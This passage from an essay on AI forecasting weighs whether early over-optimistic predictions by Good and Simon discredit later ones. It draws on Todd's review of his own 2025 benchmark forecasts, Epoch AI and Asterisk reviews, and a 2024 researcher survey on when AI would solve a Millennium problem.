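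The way the forecasts were collected also biases the collection. The searchers worked for MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers with other acquaintances, for instance in machine learning, might have found a rather different set, and he found several early forecasts himself that the collection lacks. Eight forecasts are enough to show that some prominent people were much too optimistic, but the polls by RAND and Michie are a better source for what their colleagues thought. Those polls show later dates and much more disagreement.

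### Whether the early errors discredit later forecasts

Muehlhauser undertook his study partly to test the common view that AI forecasts are always hype and that a sensible reader should add several decades to any date. He tried to imagine what he would have believed in the early 1960s. With less than 15 hours of reading, and conversations mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their expectations. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with doubters such as Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he was judging with hindsight. But if he is right, a careful reader could have rejected the early dates by examining the arguments, without relying on a general rule about forecasters.

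Recent forecasts are more direct evidence against such a rule. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public were among those who expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

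Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but models passed 32 per cent within months and had nearly reached 97 per cent by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

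Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between it and the older one. He had also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a benchmark score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the equivalent later step is from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12. Hedging between two trends is sensible, but it led Todd astray in 2025 because the faster trend continued. The same approach would have helped von Foerster's readers in 1960, when the faster trend was about to end.

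His review covers a short period and mostly concerns test scores and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and they were right. His estimate that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Other reviews have less lopsided results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits, six years later, a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judges their overall sense of the pace "just right".

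Good's and Simon's forecasts were too early, but one later long-range forecast was much too late. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI solution to a Millennium problem 21 months after the survey. Tripling the predicted wait, as Good's and Simon's errors might have suggested, would have moved the date to about 2114 and roughly tripled the error.

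Good and Simon expected the wait to be roughly a third as long as it was, while the researchers of 2024 expected it to be about seventeen times as long as it was, so no single adjustment can correct both errors. Some forecasters can now also learn from their mistakes sooner. Armstrong and colleagues point out that experts judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and people who predict the date of human-level AI hardly ever do. Good was old before his first date passed. Todd saw his errors within months, changed his method by the end of 2025 and found his forecasts more accurate afterwards. That is some reason to trust present forecasts a year or two ahead, but learning from forecasts twenty years ahead is still as hard as it was in 1958.
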